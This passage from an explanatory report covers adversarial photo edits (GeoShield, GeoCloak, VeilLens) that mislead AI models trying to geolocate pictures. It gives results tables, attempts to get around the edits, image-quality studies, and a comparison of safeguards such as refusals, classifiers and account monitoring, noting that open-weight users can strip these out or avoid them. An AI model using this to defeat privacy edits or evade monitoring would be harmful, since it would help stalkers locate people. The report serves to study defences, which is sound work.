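Here V(x) is GeoCLIP's numerical description of the picture, L(G′) is its description of the false location, and sim measures how similar the two descriptions are. The penalties keep the picture smooth and its edges in place.

Two other systems, both called GeoCloak, change the objects in the picture. In Wu and colleagues' version, one AI agent lists the clues and guesses the location, and another edits the most revealing small details. The software undoes any edit that changes the main subject or alters the picture too much. The cycle repeats until the first agent gets the country wrong, up to a limit of 20 turns. In one picture from Rabat, the system gave a car a French number plate and replaced a Moroccan sofa with a European one, which moved the guess to Oran in Algeria.

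*GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the other version. It makes three pictures, one with a clue removed, one with a clue replaced and one with a clue added, and keeps the one that moves o3's guess the farthest. VeilLens, by Jin and colleagues, lets users choose how much to reveal, from the city block to the wider region, and accept or reject individual edits.

| Method | Model trying to locate the photo | Measure | Original photos | Edited photos |
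|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5 | Within 1 km | 19.1% | 2.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Within 1 km | 19.4% | 2.3% |
| GeoCloak (Wu and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Right city | 51.3% | 13.8% |
| GeoCloak (Wu and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | Right city | 39.5% | 12.2% |
| GeoCloak (Xu and colleagues) | GPT-5 | Right city | 32.2% | 9.5% |
| VeilLens | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Within 500 m | 40.2% | 14.6% |

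The studies used different photos, so the table doesn't show which method is best. All four methods prevented most of the models' successes, though a stalker with several edited pictures would still have a fair chance.

### Does the protection last?

Adding noise to photographs seems to work less well against newer models. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GeoShield removed 46% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers but only 35% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. GeoCloak's figure fell less, from 80% to 73%. Against OpenAI's models, GeoShield's figure fell from 62% for o3 to 57% for GPT-5.4, and GeoCloak's from 72% to 69%. Wang and colleagues found that GeoShield barely hindered Opus 4.5 on DoxBench's pictures of people at home. The model still placed 17.1% of the pictures within 1 km of their true location.

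None of these studies reports results for Mythos or any GPT-6 model, so the protection may now be weaker than the table suggests. A stalker can also save a picture and try again next year with a better model, and the picture's owner can't strengthen the protection on the saved copy.

Someone who suspects that a photo has been edited to hide its location can try to get around the edit. When Wu and colleagues told five models to ignore clues that looked manipulated, the share of protected photos they matched to the right city rose from 11.1% to 15.9%, still far below the 43.4% for the originals. Wang and colleagues' method was more vulnerable. On a subset of the photos, Opus 4.5 placed none of the protected pictures within 1 km. It placed 10% within that distance after the researchers shrank and compressed the pictures, as a social media site might. After they used software designed to remove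 such edits, it placed 13%, compared with 20% of unprotected pictures cleaned in the same way. They describe the method as robust because the average error stayed large, but a large average error does little for the people whose photos were located correctly.

People who post often also have to edit consistently. Suppose a woman posts ten pictures taken near her home, and GPT-5 succeeds at the rates in the table. If its guesses were independent, the chance that at least one landed within 1 km would fall from 88% to 21% if she edited all ten pictures, or to 34% if she forgot one. The real figures are probably lower, because the guesses wouldn't be independent, but a single unedited picture can still raise the risk considerably. Her old pictures also stay unprotected unless she replaces them, and other people may have copies.

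### What editing does to the picture

The newer methods leave photos looking fairly natural. Two people who compared edited photos with the originals gave Wu and colleagues' system an average of 4.43 out of 5 for overall quality, and GeoShield 2.53. Three raters scored Wang and colleagues' method above 4.85 for both naturalness and similarity. In Xu and colleagues' blind test, 20 people called 85.4% of the edited photos natural, compared with 98.1% of the originals. In Jin and colleagues' study of 25 people, 70.7% of responses favoured the protected picture, but only about half the participants said they would use VeilLens for everyday sharing now.

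Editing a photo to hide where it was taken can leave it looking natural but false, and much of the protection comes from the false details. Covering the most revealing clue with a white patch reduced o3's success at naming the city only from 28.6% to 25.4%, because the model relied on the other clues. When Xu and colleagues erased the clue and filled in the gap, the model still succeeded 22.1% of the time. Adding a misleading clue lowered the rate to 13.2%. In one example, a plaque honouring the Cuban writer José Martí moved the model's guess from Columbus, Ohio, to Coral Gables, Florida.

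A false plaque in a selfie is unlikely to bother anyone, but in a picture of a flood or a police beating, it could send relief workers or investigators to the wrong place and give a government grounds to dismiss the picture as fake. A false plaque could also send a stalker to a stranger's street. People who use these tools would do better to keep the original picture, choose edits that only remove details when that is enough, and avoid the tools altogether for pictures meant as evidence.

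The protection takes time and money too. Wu and colleagues' system takes a median of 8.3 minutes and $0.32 per picture, and Wang and colleagues' takes about two minutes on a powerful graphics card. Wu and colleagues' system also needs the true location, and in its main version the user sends that location to an AI company along with the picture. Running the system on open-weight models avoids sending the company this information. On one set of photos, the open-weight version reduced the tested models' average success at naming the city from 24.1% to 7.4%, while the main version reduced it to 4.0%.

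An ordinary image editor may already provide much of the benefit. Jin and colleagues found that editing pictures directly with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at locating them to within 500 metres to 17.4%, close to the 14.6% achieved with VeilLens. But when Xu and colleagues simply asked Google's image model to hide the location in a few pictures, it changed unrelated parts of the scene and left some clues in place, so users would still need to check the result.

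### Limiting the data at the source

Property sites could take down interior photos once a home is sold or let. This would leave fewer images for tools such as Raven to search, though companies may already hold copies. Few people need pictures of a home that is no longer available, so little would be lost. Google also blurs homes on Street View when residents ask. That hides the front of the house, but a model may still identify the street from the neighbours' houses.

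Blurring facilities in satellite images can do more harm than good, because the blurred patches show which sites are sensitive. In 2018, Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists used the blurred patches on the Russian service Yandex Maps to find more than 300 sensitive sites in Israel and Turkey. Other services showed many of the same places clearly.

Governments and satellite operators can also hold back new images. In March 2025, the United States temporarily cut Ukraine off from a government service that provides images from the American company Maxar. In a milder case, European images of Gaza and parts of the West Bank arrived a day late in October 2026. Delays can protect troops and vehicles, which may have moved by the time an image appears. They do little for a factory or a telephone exchange, which stays in place and already appears in years of archived images. Delays also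 slow down people documenting an attack.

American licensing rules reflect how hard it is for one country to restrict images. A law from the 1990s stops American companies from selling pictures of Israel sharper than those foreign competitors sell. For years, regulators set the limit at two metres per pixel. In 2020, they began allowing images as sharp as 40 centimetres per pixel because foreign companies were already selling images sharper than the old limit. The general licensing rules adopted that year similarly place the fewest conditions on satellites whose images are no better than those available abroad.

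Such rules can delay the spread of a new kind of image, but they can't recall images that buyers already have. They may still help protect facilities that a model could identify only with unusually sharp or frequent pictures. To find these facilities, regulators would need tests that measure how well models identify each site at different image qualities.

### Which safeguards survive open-weight models?

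| Safeguard | Locating people | Identifying facilities | If the model is open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and vaguer answers | Deter casual users | Hard to apply without blocking ordinary research | The user can remove them |
| Classifiers and account monitoring | Best at catching repeated searches for one person | Could catch someone compiling a list of targets | Work only if a hosting company runs them |
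| Vetted access | Preserves precise answers for investigators | Preserves them for researchers and relief workers | Irrelevant, because anyone can download the model |
| Editing photos | Reduces success, but only for edited pictures | Rarely possible, because someone else takes the picture | Still works, at least in part |
| Limits on data | Useful for pictures of homes | Useful for new images, weak for archived ones | Still work if the user has no copy |

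A company that rents out access to open-weight models could monitor users the same way any other AI provider does. This would stop some impulsive users, but a government could avoid the monitoring because it can afford to run the models on its own computers. A Chinese developer of software for attacking air defences, whom Anthropic banned from using Claude, was already running another model on an internal network.

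To protect ordinary people, the most reasonable combination is probably to limit chatbots to city-level answers about strangers' homes, more closely monitor accounts that keep asking about one person, and offer free photo-editing tools to people at risk. Social media sites could offer the editing when people upload a picture, so that they don't have to find the software or send their address to another company. The measures complement each other because editing helps against open-weight models, while the limits on chatbots help people who never edit their pictures.

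Fewer good safeguards exist for facilities. If models refused to say what buildings are for, they would hinder people who study power networks, pollution or nuclear weapons, and an attacker could still use an open-weight model with archived images. Monitoring for users who assemble lists of targets seems more promising, because most researchers don't ask which sites to strike first. Where a model might reveal an obscure weak point in a power or telephone network, the owner could add a backup that keeps the network running if that point fails. A backup costs far more than a classifier, but it works whichever model the attacker uses.
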